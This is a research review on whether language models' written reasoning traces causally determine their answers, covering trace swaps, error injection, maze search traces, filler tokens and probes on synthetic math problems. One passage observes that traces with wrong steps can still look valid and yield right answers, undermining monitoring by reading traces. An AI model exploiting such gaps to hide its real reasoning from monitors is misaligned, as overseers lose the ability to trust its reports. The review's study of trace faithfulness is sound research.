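An experimenter can give a model a complete trace written by another model instead of editing digits. Dalton (2026) did this in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, using checkpoints (saved versions) of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The first checkpoint comes from supervised fine-tuning. The final one was also trained on preferences between responses and then by reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

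Both checkpoints wrote out their reasoning for 100 sums of two- and four-digit numbers. Each then received its own traces and the other's, cut off just before the final answer, and completed them.

| | No trace | Fine-tuned checkpoint's traces | Final checkpoint's traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned checkpoint answers | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Final checkpoint answers | 98% | 91% | 95% |

Accuracy depended mainly on which checkpoint had written the trace. The fine-tuned checkpoint's traces led to the right answer on 90 of the problems and the final checkpoint's on 97, and both checkpoints scored close to these numbers when given the traces. Accuracy was slightly lower with a trace than without one, since both checkpoints could already solve nearly all of these sums.

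On ten problems, both checkpoints could answer correctly without a trace, but the fine-tuned checkpoint had written a trace with a wrong answer. After reading that trace, the fine-tuned checkpoint repeated the wrong answer all ten times, while the final checkpoint repeated it seven times and recovered three times. So a model can repeat a trace's wrong answer even when it can answer correctly without the trace. Ten problems are too few to show that the later training made the model less likely to do this, and Dalton finds no reliable difference in how the two checkpoints respond to traces overall.

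When Dalton stopped the traces two-thirds of the way through and asked for an answer, accuracy was only 17 to 22 percent, even though the models could do the same sums almost perfectly with no trace. A partial calculation seems to bias the model toward intermediate numbers, so a low score on an interrupted trace doesn't prove that the missing steps were necessary.

Dalton also prevented the model from attending to the line where it adds a carry. Hiding that line changed the relevant digit no more often than hiding a random line did. Hiding the preceding line as well, where the carry first appears, disrupted the final checkpoint more than hiding a random pair of lines did. The carry appears in both lines, so the model may need only one of them. But hiding both also affected other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the damage may not come only from losing the carry.

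Changing the carry inside the network was much harder. Dalton could partly predict carries from the activations, but swapping the activations that seemed to represent them produced the expected answer in only 1.6 percent of tests on the fine-tuned checkpoint and 12.5 percent on the final one. The carry may be spread over more of the network than the swap covered.

### Easy problems and hard ones

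An error is also more likely to spread to the answer when the problem is harder for the model. Jia and Mu changed a number in one step of a correct solution, removed everything after it and let the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school word problems and 64.5 percent on harder multistep arithmetic. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were about 12 and 78 percent. The size of the numerical change made little difference.

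This fits the idea that a model answers easy sums directly and needs its written steps for hard ones, provided that it wasn't just correcting the errors. Jia and Mu used another language model to distinguish silent bypass from self-correction. Among continuations that avoided a wrong answer, the share it classed as bypass ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on the instructions it was given.

Models trained specifically for long reasoning are especially good at recovering from wrong steps. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine such models. The models usually recovered, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check", although some disruptions more than tripled the length of the reasoning. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased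 the reasoning without changing its content, expressions of doubt became rarer and accuracy fell. The models' output therefore clearly depended on the text of the reasoning, even when an error in it didn't change their answer.

A model's use of its intermediate steps can depend more on whether it can reach the answer without them than on the task's difficulty. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited structured steps for which a program can calculate the new correct outcome. In one task, the model listed the values of a short Python function's variables and then predicted the function's output. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an output consistent with its own list 74 percent of the time, but it was consistent both before and after an edit only 16 percent of the time. It could still see the function and its input, so it could ignore the altered list. When the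 task was to add up the points on a grading checklist, which the model can't easily bypass, the figures were 83 and 70 percent.

Somov and colleagues also found that models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. Some of the apparent disregard for edits came from poor calculation, since the problem largely disappeared when an external tool computed the outcome from the steps.

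Harder problems don't always make the steps more influential. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models chains of two to six lookups among made-up words. They counted an edit as successful only if the model reached the exact answer that the altered step implied. In Qwen3-4B, changing the word in the text succeeded 88.2 percent of the time. Replacing the activations at that word, with the text unchanged, succeeded 76.9 percent of the time, and this rate varied little with chain length. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate for replacing activations fell from 68 percent with two lookups to 30 percent with six.

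Part of the conflict with Jia and Mu may come from scoring. A weak model makes more ordinary mistakes on a hard problem. These mistakes make the model look more dependent on its steps if any wrong answer after an edit counts as error propagation, and less dependent if only the answer that follows from the edited step counts.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much models rely on their steps. But their comparison may understate it, because replacing activations in one layer leaves the original word in the text, where the model can still use it.

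### When the trace states the answer

A trace can control the answer even if the model does no calculation with its steps. Many worked solutions end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24", so the model only has to copy the number. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested how much this affects corruption experiments by giving the model grade-school word problems with complete solutions to read before answering.

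Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points, mostly because it changed the number that the model copied from the final answer sentence. When Garcia removed that sentence and kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer sentence independently. These are the model's accuracies:

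| | Right answer sentence | Wrong answer sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Correct reasoning made models somewhat less likely to follow a wrong final sentence, but that sentence influenced their answers far more than the reasoning did. Larger models follow the wrong sentence less often. In a related test, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 followed it 30 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for Qwen 2.5-32B.

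Garcia proposes that researchers first check how well the model does from the question alone, report where the trace states its answer, and corrupt every part of the trace instead of just one. Removing the answer sentence can itself cause errors. When Garcia replaced it with "Let me verify this computation", Phi-3-mini gave 58 of 100 answers with the wrong sign.

Addition scratchpads have the same weakness, even though they contain no such sentence. The A digits in Lee and colleagues' scratchpads are the answer in reverse, and the last "res" in Havrilla and Iyer's traces is the answer. Changing an early carry in a finished scratchpad may therefore have no effect, because the model can copy the result from further down. Jia and Mu cut the trace after the edit, so the model can't copy the result and has to continue from the wrong carry. The replayed Olmo traces stopped before the final answer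 but could already contain all of its digits. Dalton leaves open whether the models calculated from the text, checked their answer against it or just extracted the result.

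## Mazes trained with search traces from other mazes

Most of the corrupted addition scratchpads still held something useful, such as correct carries or enough right digits to average over. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to solve mazes with traces that belonged to other mazes. These models did about as well as models trained on the right traces, and sometimes much better. So a trace can help a model even when it contains no information about the problem at hand. But the same study contains a good deal of evidence that models trained on correct traces don't ignore what they write.

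### How a search becomes a trace

The traces record the work of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route from a start to a goal. For each cell n that it reaches, A* calculates

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls. It keeps a list of open cells, which it has found but not explored, and a list of closed cells, which it has finished with. At each step it closes the open cell with the lowest f and opens that cell's accessible neighbors. Once it closes the goal, it follows the route back to the start.

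Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A**, turned these operations into text. Here is their format for a 3 × 3 maze in which the start is at (0, 0), the goal is at (2, 1), and a wall blocks (0, 1):

```
create 0 0 c0 c3
close  0 0 c0 c3
create 1 0 c1 c2
close  1 0 c1 c2
create 1 1 c2 c1
create 2 0 c2 c1
close  2 0 c2 c1
create 2 1 c3 c0
close  2 1 c3 c0
plan 0 0  plan 1 0  plan 2 0  plan 2 1
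```

A "create" line opens a cell and a "close" line closes it. The two numbers marked "c" are g and h. After closing (1, 0), the search has two open cells with a total of 3. It picks (2, 0), which is next to the goal.

Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on such traces. On more than 90 percent of new mazes, the models wrote a trace thousands of tokens long, followed by the plan, with no wrong tokens. The version of A* in this test broke ties in a fixed way, so each maze had only one correct sequence. The models couldn't have recalled these traces whole, because every line depends on where the new maze's walls are. They must have computed the lines, but this doesn't prove that they used them to find the plan.

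Lehnert and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the shortest successful traces the models themselves had written. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the resulting model, Searchformer, found the best solution 93.7 percent of the time with up to 26.8 percent fewer search steps than A*. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the shorter text should not be treated as a better search algorithm, because A* is already provably optimal.

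Valmeekam and colleagues added a checker that replays a trace line by line, keeping its own lists of open and closed cells. Traces can run to thousands of tokens, and the checker rejects one at the first line that is malformed, enters a wall, creates a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that isn't open. The trace must also reach the goal and agree with the plan. If the model left out "create 2 0" in the example, the checker would reject the trace at "close 2 0". The listed errors don't include closing a cell when A* would rank another open cell ahead of it, so a valid trace need not follow A*'s order.

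### The wrong trace and the right plan

Each training set had 500,000 mazes on 30 × 30 grids. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B with a small vocabulary, which reduced it to about 380 million parameters, and it started from random weights. One training set came from Wilson's algorithm, which generates mazes without loops, so only one route connects any two cells. The other used Lehnert and colleagues' method of scattering walls at random, which allows loops.

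Valmeekam and colleagues trained some models on plans alone and others on correct traces followed by plans. For a third group, they shuffled the traces among the mazes but kept each plan with its own maze. They tested every model on 1,000 new mazes from each of five generators. Kruskal's algorithm and randomized depth-first search (DFS) also make mazes without loops, while the Drunkard's Walk makes open caves. Any legal route to the goal counted as correct, even if it wasn't the shortest. The table gives the percentage of correct plans.

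| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, plans only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

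The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They typically began by closing a cell that wasn't the start, or by moving into a wall, and went on to describe a search of a maze other than the one they were given. Then they gave a correct plan for the given maze.

The large gaps in the last two rows remained when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training with different starting weights, and the swapped model's results changed little when they shuffled the traces differently. But they report no plans-only model for the mazes with random walls, so we don't know how much of the 95.4 percent a model trained without traces could have reached.

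### Evidence that correct traces were in use

Valmeekam and colleagues argue that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct plan, because some correct plans followed invalid traces, though not many did. When the model trained on correct Wilson traces solved a maze, its trace was valid 97.7 percent of the time on Wilson mazes, 97.2 percent on Kruskal mazes and 92.0 percent on DFS mazes. For the model trained on random walls, the figure ranged from 81 to 93 percent. The reported figures for a second run of that model are much lower, from 19 to 62 percent. However, each is slightly below the model's accuracy on the same mazes, so they may be percentages of all mazes instead of correct plans.

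Invalid traces rarely led to correct plans. Across all five test sets, about 43 percent of the Wilson model's responses had a trace without errors and about 43 percent had a correct plan, and these were almost entirely the same responses. After an invalid trace, the plan was correct only about 3 percent of the time for the Wilson model and 10 percent for the model trained on random walls. This is partly because many responses reached the length limit before producing a valid plan. Even excluding every malformed trace, the figures rise to at most 8 and 21 percent.

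A hard maze could cause errors in both the trace and a separately computed plan, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the models used their traces. The comparison with swapped traces makes that more likely. On the Drunkard caves, the model trained on swapped traces scored 95.4 percent and the one trained on correct traces scored 62.1 percent, with the same architecture, training mazes and plans. If the correct-trace model had ignored its trace, it should have been able to learn the same solution as the swapped-trace model. A plausible reason for the gap is that the correct-trace model relied on a long search that often went wrong, while the swapped-trace model could write much the same kind of trace for any maze and its plan didn't depend on the trace. Only 4 percent of the swapped-trace model's traces were malformed, against 31 percent for the correct-trace model.

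The study doesn't give the model trained on correct traces a trace from another maze to see whether its plan changes, which would be the direct test.

### Loops, longer searches and empty grids

Training on Wilson mazes worked fairly well for other mazes without loops and hardly at all for mazes with loops. For the model trained on correct traces, this may be another case of a missing step, like 4 + 4 + 1 in the addition experiment. In a maze without loops, A* never reaches the same cell by two routes, so the training traces include no examples of what to do when that happens. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on swapped traces doesn't need that rule and also failed on most of the mazes with loops.

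Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose correct traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, and tested it on shorter and longer searches.

| Length of the correct trace | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

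They conclude that the model learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism. The drop in accuracy is steeper than a constant error rate per token would produce, since that would turn 67.8 percent within the training range into roughly 52 and 48 percent on the two longer groups. But length tests on parity and counting showed that models can fail at unfamiliar positions even when they have the right rule, and this experiment didn't control for that. It also didn't include a model trained on swapped traces, so it doesn't show whether correct traces help or hurt on longer searches.

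If a model carries out the search, it should write more when the search is longer. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson model's trace lengths ranked the mazes almost exactly as A*'s did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The ordinary correlation was only 0.40, probably because a few traces ran far too long. On mazes with random walls, both correlations were 0.02. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of model on 100 grids with no walls. The model solved five of them, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

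Palod and colleagues infer that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computation it needs, and that the match on Wilson mazes comes from approximate recall. Their results rule out a search procedure that works on any grid, but not step execution on familiar mazes, where a model that carried out A* would produce the same close match. An empty grid also isn't easy for a model that has seen only narrow corridors, because the grid consists entirely of loops.

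### Mixed traces and answer rewards

In another set of experiments on 50,000 Wilson mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues varied the share of traces they swapped. Accuracy was 64.7 percent with a quarter of the traces swapped and 60.0 percent with three-quarters swapped. With all of them swapped, it rose to at least the level of a model trained entirely on correct traces. They interpret this U-shaped curve as evidence that traces need to be consistent but don't need to be correct.

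The curve also fits a model that uses its trace whenever the trace is useful. Training on a mixture of valid and swapped traces gives such a model two ways of solving a maze, with no way to tell in advance which one applies. Havrilla and Iyer's addition models had similar trouble, doing worse with most lines missing at random than with no lines at all. Even with half of the training traces swapped, 81 percent of the maze model's correct plans on Wilson mazes followed a valid trace. The model must have either written valid traces more often than it saw them in training or been right more often after a valid trace than after an invalid one.

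Valmeekam and colleagues then trained several models further with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes. The table shows results before and after this training on the type of maze each model was trained on.

| Earlier training | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97% → 98% |
| Wilson, three-quarters swapped | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30% → 13% |
| Wilson, all swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0 → 0 |
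| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81% → 43% |
| Random walls, all swapped | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0 → 0 |

Accuracy rose every time, while trace validity rose, fell or stayed the same. We should expect this when the reward depends on the plan and not on the trace.

The model may still have been using its search despite the fall from 81 to 43 percent. The share of its responses whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't open rose from 18 to 40 percent. A model that skips "create" lines in an otherwise sensible search would make this error, and the checker can't distinguish such an abbreviated search from nonsense.

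### Dots and pauses

The swapped traces might have helped by giving the network more positions to compute in. Pfau and colleagues had shown that this can happen with a row of dots. In their main task, each input is a short list of digits, and the question is whether any three inputs cancel out:

$$x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv 0 \pmod{10}.$$

The model can add one pair of inputs at each dot's position, and the next layer can check whether a third input cancels the sum. With 12 inputs, a four-layer transformer answered every test problem correctly when it had dots and 66 percent correctly, close to guessing, when it had to answer immediately. To check that the model was using the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze most of a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98 percent with 60 percent of the original number.

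The model learned this from training examples half of which had the pair sums written out in place of the dots. The sums always came in the same order, and none depended on another. When every example had dots, accuracy stayed at about 71 percent on a slightly longer version of the task. When the written examples instead showed a search whose later steps depended on earlier results, the dots didn't help in eight of nine runs.

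The maze models trained on swapped traces had neither advantage. They never saw a correct trace for any maze, and later steps in A* search depend on earlier ones. Pfau and colleagues' results suggest that these models shouldn't have learned to use the extra positions. But they had 11 times as many parameters and many more layers, which may have made the learning easier.

Language models can also benefit from extra positions if they get enough training with them. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added a pause token, which the model reads but never has to predict. A one-billion-parameter model improved on eight of nine tasks when both its pretraining and its fine-tuning included pauses. The largest gain was 18 percentage points, on a test of finding answers in a passage. On grade-school math problems, accuracy rose only from 7.5 to 8.5 percent. With pauses in fine-tuning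 alone, the gains were fewer and smaller, and the math score fell.

When Pfau and colleagues wrote their paper, tests of commercial models had found no benefit from dots, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61 to 70 percent on a two-step question about the positions of letters. Kimi K2's accuracy on sums of two recalled facts rose from 27.3 to 35.6 percent when it read a sequence of numbers before answering. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which suggests that the models were using the extra positions to work on the question.

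The maze study had no control with dots or pauses, so it can't tell us whether a swapped trace is better than meaningless filler.

### What an irrelevant search can teach

Unlike dots, a swapped trace is also something the model has to learn to predict. To predict a search of any maze, a model must learn which coordinates are next to each other and how distances change from one cell to the next. These skills are useful for planning a route, and a model trained only on plans gets far less practice at them. If this explanation is right, the traces help during training, and the model might not need them afterwards.

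There is some evidence that search traces can help in this way. In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on A* traces after randomly removing parts of them, and occasionally the whole trace. When told to skip the trace at test time, the model found a shortest path in 80 percent of 30 × 30 mazes, compared with 30 percent for a model trained only on plans. (Each maze counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded, so these scores aren't comparable with the ones above.) However, the remaining parts of the traces were correct, so the model may have learned about search as well as about grids.

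If swapped traces mainly teach general facts about grids, they should do little for a model that already knows those facts. Valmeekam and colleagues ran an approximate test of this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the traces in plain English.

| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
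| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

They consider these results largely consistent with their other results, because the swapped traces led to far higher accuracy than the 1.3 percent the model scored on Wilson mazes before fine-tuning. But a model trained on plans alone did at least as well on every maze type except random walls, where both models failed almost completely. The extra positions therefore seem not to have helped this model. Correct traces raised accuracy on DFS mazes by 21 points, and every correct plan there followed a valid trace, so the content of the traces mattered here.

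However, the English trace that Valmeekam and colleagues print as an example runs backwards, from the goal to the start, and its first line already gives the length of the route. If all the training traces were in this order, the model would have needed to do much of the search before it began to write.

Valmeekam and colleagues claim that traces don't have to be meaningful, not that they never can be. They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of it. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati, one of those colleagues, compares it to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. The comparison suits the models trained on swapped traces, but it poorly describes a model whose plans are almost always wrong when its search is wrong.

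### Inefficient searches that teach better

Some correct traces are much easier to learn from than others. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find the shortest path through a network of points arranged in layers, with connections of different lengths. The efficient method finds the shortest path to every point in one layer before moving to the next, and took 33 steps on average. The inefficient method follows one path as deep as it goes, then returns to revise earlier results, and took 58.

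Models trained on the inefficient traces found the best path more often, even when both groups trained on the same total number of tokens. Because the inefficient traces were longer, the models trained on them saw about a third fewer problems. Extra length alone didn't help. When Alberghi and colleagues wrote every step of the efficient search twice, the traces became longer than the inefficient ones, but accuracy fell slightly. Traces that explored paths in random order were also longer than the efficient ones, but gave the worst results of the three orders.

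Alberghi and colleagues' explanation is that a deep search usually continues from the line just written, which makes the next token easier to predict. Their models were more confident when writing such traces. The maze results need a different explanation, although this one sounds like the consistency that Valmeekam and colleagues have in mind. A model can't predict from the maze it is given where a swapped search will start or which walls it will meet, so swapped traces are harder to predict than correct ones. Yet the models trained on swapped traces did as well or better.

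## Grade-school problems whose written solutions can be checked

In a re-test published in September 2026, Puduppully and colleagues, a group that included two researchers from the maze study, tried the same swap on arithmetic word problems. Models trained on solutions to other problems did worse than models trained with no solutions at all. The benchmark came from earlier work that had reached almost the opposite conclusion to the maze study, that models trained on written solutions learn to reason and plan.

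### Manatees modulo 23

The benchmark is iGSM, a program that generates word problems loosely modeled on GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school math questions. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built it so that they would know exactly which quantities each problem involves and how they depend on one another. Here is a short problem that Puduppully and colleagues use as an example, in slightly more natural English:

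```
Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
Each manatee has 18 ilea.
Each estuary has 2 walruses.
Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
How many organs does each salt marsh have?
```

The solution defines one quantity at a time and gives it a letter. In shortened form:

```
ilea per manatee              w = 18
manatees per marsh            A = 3 + w = 21
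salivary glands per manatee   Q = A = 21
organs per manatee            m = Q + w = 16
organs per marsh              z = A × m = 14
```

The arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. For example, 21 + 18 makes 16 instead of 39. Every value lies between 0 and 22, which keeps the sums easy, and a model's mistakes therefore mostly come from choosing the wrong steps.

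In the problem's dependency graph, arrows run from each quantity to the ones calculated from it, such as from w to A and m. No sentence gives the number of organs per manatee or per marsh, so the model has to treat ilea and salivary glands as organs and leave out the walruses. The training solutions contain only the steps that the question needs, in an order that lets each step use earlier results. This problem takes five operations, because setting or copying a value counts as an operation.

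### Longer problems, short solutions and hidden plans

Ye and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct. These models solved 99.1 percent of new problems with 15 operations, 91.8 percent of those with 20 and 76.8 percent of those with 23. Models trained on problems with up to 21 operations solved 83 percent of those with 32.

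The models can't have recalled whole solutions. Even if we ignore the numbers and names, problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution patterns, and the test problems used only patterns that Ye and colleagues had kept out of the training data. In the conference version, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), they add that the test problems needed more steps than the training problems but were about as long in tokens. This avoids the unfamiliar token positions that make length tests on parity and mazes hard to interpret.

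In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, Davis (2024) criticizes the test. There are only 1,587 possible additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23, the sentences follow a few templates, and the longer problems contain more of the same sentences. So the test doesn't require any step that was missing from training, much like a test on longer sums. But the models still had to choose the right steps and put them in a workable order, which they couldn't do by recalling single calculations.

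The average correct solution also contained 0.00 unneeded quantities, to two decimal places. A person would probably work out which quantities are needed by starting from the question and working backward, noting for example that the organs per marsh depend on the organs per manatee. The training solutions leave this planning out and start with the most basic quantities. A model that writes only the needed steps must therefore identify them some other way.

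Ye and colleagues looked for this knowledge with probes. They froze a trained model, cut the text off at a chosen point and appended the name of a quantity. They then trained a linear classifier on the last layer's activations, along with a small adjustment to the input layer so that the model could handle the new format. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, the probe predicted whether the solution would need the quantity with 99.8 percent accuracy on problems with 15 operations and 94.7 percent on problems with 23. Puduppully and colleagues found that 60 percent of problems with 23 operations contain no unneeded statement, which makes the second figure less impressive.

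Other probes could identify which quantities the model had already calculated, what their values were and which ones it could calculate next. The probes generally did much better on trained models than on a network with random weights, so most of the information must have come from training on the problems.

Earlier layers identified needed quantities close to the question in the dependency graph, and later layers identified more distant ones. A 20-layer model also averaged 94 percent accuracy across the tests, while a 4-layer model with about twice as many parameters averaged 69 percent. We should expect this if the solutions include the arithmetic but not the plan, since the network then has to work out the plan within its layers. Ye and colleagues note that a model would need less depth if it wrote out the backward planning.

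Davis accepts the finding about minimal solutions but thinks the probe for needed quantities adds nothing to it, because a model couldn't reliably write minimal solutions without first working out the whole solution. I don't think that follows for a model that writes one step at a time, since it only has to determine that the next step is needed.

 The probe shows that information about all the quantities is available from the start.

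Ye and colleagues also found that the models had worked out which quantities depend on which before they reached the question. They describe this as a skill beyond what the training data require. Davis replies that the models are trained to predict the next token, and that knowing the dependencies helps with this. Working out the dependencies early also helps when the question comes last, because it leaves less to do once the network reaches the question.

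### Right answers after invalid traces

Ye and colleagues counted only fully correct solutions, so their scores don't measure how often a model reaches the right answer through faulty steps. Puduppully and colleagues trained models the same way but scored the answers and the written steps, or traces, separately. Their program checks that every letter is defined before it is used, that each step uses exactly the quantities the dependency graph prescribes, that the arithmetic is right and that the trace ends with the quantity to be found. It doesn't check which operation combines the quantities, so a few traces that pass lead to wrong answers.

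The table gives percentages for a model trained only on correct, minimal traces. Each row covers 4,096 problems.

| Operations | Right answers | Invalid traces | Right answers that had an invalid trace | Invalid traces that had a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 41 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 19.8 | 7.5 | 32 |
| 21 | 77.8 | 29.1 | 12.5 | 33 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 43.3 | 21.4 | 34 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 31.6 | 32 |

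Puduppully and colleagues emphasize the rise from 0.5 to 31.6 percent. On longer problems, a right answer is much weaker evidence that the trace is valid. At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces with right answers passed every check that doesn't involve the problem itself. Someone who read one of these traces without the problem would find every letter defined and all the arithmetic correct. This is a concern for anyone who monitors models by reading their traces.

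But about a third of invalid traces led to a right answer at every length from 20 to 23 operations, so the answers didn't become more detached from the traces as problems got longer. The headline figure rose because invalid traces became far more common.

At 23 operations, 750 right answers followed an invalid trace, and many of these also have a simple explanation. In 377 of them, the error was a step that used the wrong quantity. In 234 of those cases, the mistake happened to leave the value unchanged. One trace, for example, should have added 7 to the number of organs in an owl but added it to the number of cells, and both were 0. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. A model that executes its steps and sometimes picks the wrong quantity would produce such cases. Another 352 traces didn't parse, for instance because they used an undefined letter, and it is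 less clear why those answers were still right.

Puduppully and colleagues say that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that they didn't measure whether traces reflect the computation behind the answer. They don't claim that the answers came from something other than the traces.

The 31.6 percent may also be too high for a better-trained model. At 23 operations, their model gave a right answer with a valid trace 39.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for Ye and colleagues' model. Doubling the training barely helped. If a third of the stronger model's remaining 23.2 percent of solutions also ended in right answers, about 9 percent of its right answers would have invalid traces.

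### Padded solutions and re-asked questions

Puduppully and colleagues also question whether minimal solutions are evidence of planning. They trained models on padded solutions, which calculate every quantity in the problem, including those the question doesn't need. On 15-operation problems, these models wrote an average of 2.5 of the 2.7 unneeded quantities available. Their traces were minimal 40 percent of the time, but 38 percent of the problems had no unneeded quantities. When models were trained on minimal solutions, 99.9 percent of their traces were minimal.

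So the models get their preference for short solutions from the training data. This is weaker evidence about whether they can plan, because even a model that only imitates the style of minimal solutions has to work out which quantities belong in the solution to a new problem. When 90 percent of the training solutions were padded and 10 percent were minimal, 74 percent of traces were minimal at 15 operations. A model that reproduced the mixture in proportion would have produced about 44 percent minimal traces, including those for problems with nothing to leave out. Part of the difference may come from always choosing the most probable next token.

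Padding lowered accuracy on shorter problems and raised it on longer ones. On problems with 15 operations, two models trained only on padded solutions got 87 and 90 percent of answers right, about 10 points below the models trained on minimal solutions. On problems with 23 operations, the same two models got 69 and 67 percent, while three models trained on minimal solutions got between 47 and 59 percent. Padded solutions are longer, so the models trained on them had probably practiced longer chains of steps.

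Re-asking, which keeps the text of a problem but asks about a different quantity, is a better test of planning. If the manatee problem asked for the number of salivary glands per manatee, the last two steps would be unnecessary. Ye and colleagues tried this and found that the models wrote slightly more unneeded quantities than usual, about 0.1 per solution. Puduppully and colleagues repeated it on standard problems and on larger ones with more irrelevant sentences. The table shows how often solutions with right answers included at least one unneeded quantity, for problems generated with 20 operations.

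| | Original question | Re-asked question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard problems | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Larger problems | 1.3% | 9.6% |

Of the unneeded quantities the model calculated, 89 to 97 percent were steps toward the original question, though such steps made up only 18 to 28 percent of the unneeded quantities available. The model almost never calculated distractors like the walruses.

Puduppully and colleagues trace this to how iGSM poses its questions. They say that a training question always asks about a quantity that nothing else depends on, so a model could write minimal solutions by following the graph to its end, without choosing steps to suit the question. That description isn't quite accurate, since Ye and colleagues print an example in which an unneeded quantity depends on the one asked about. A model that ignored the question would also have padded nearly all of its solutions to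 the re-asked problems, yet more than 90 percent of the right answers still came with minimal solutions. When the model did pad a solution to one of the larger problems, it included about eight unneeded quantities on average. The model seems to use the question to choose its steps most of the time, and occasionally to follow the chain that a typical training question would have required.

The re-test included no probes, so it doesn't overturn the evidence from hidden states, and the two sets of results are consistent. On re-asked questions, Ye and colleagues' probe for needed quantities was still right at least 89 percent of the time. When the model wrote an unneeded step, the probe had classified that step's quantity as needed in between half and five-sixths of cases, depending on the type of problem. The extra steps therefore seem to come from a faulty plan more often than from a random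 slip. But a probe can't show that the model used the plan, and neither group altered the activations or a written value to see whether the rest of the solution changed.

### Shuffled, missing and swapped steps

Puduppully and colleagues then trained models on damaged traces, always with the correct answer. In the shuffled versions, they shuffled all the tokens in the first sentences of each solution and left the remaining sentences intact. In the swapped versions, the solution came from a different problem, which in one version had the same number of operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

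| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| First 75% shuffled | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All shuffled | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| No trace | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
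| Swapped, same number of operations | 19.2 | 16.1 | 17.1 |

A model that always answered 0 would get about 15 percent right, because a total counts as zero if the problem states nothing that goes into it, and a single zero can make later products zero too. On problems with 20 or more operations, the models trained with swapped traces or no trace did hardly better than this.

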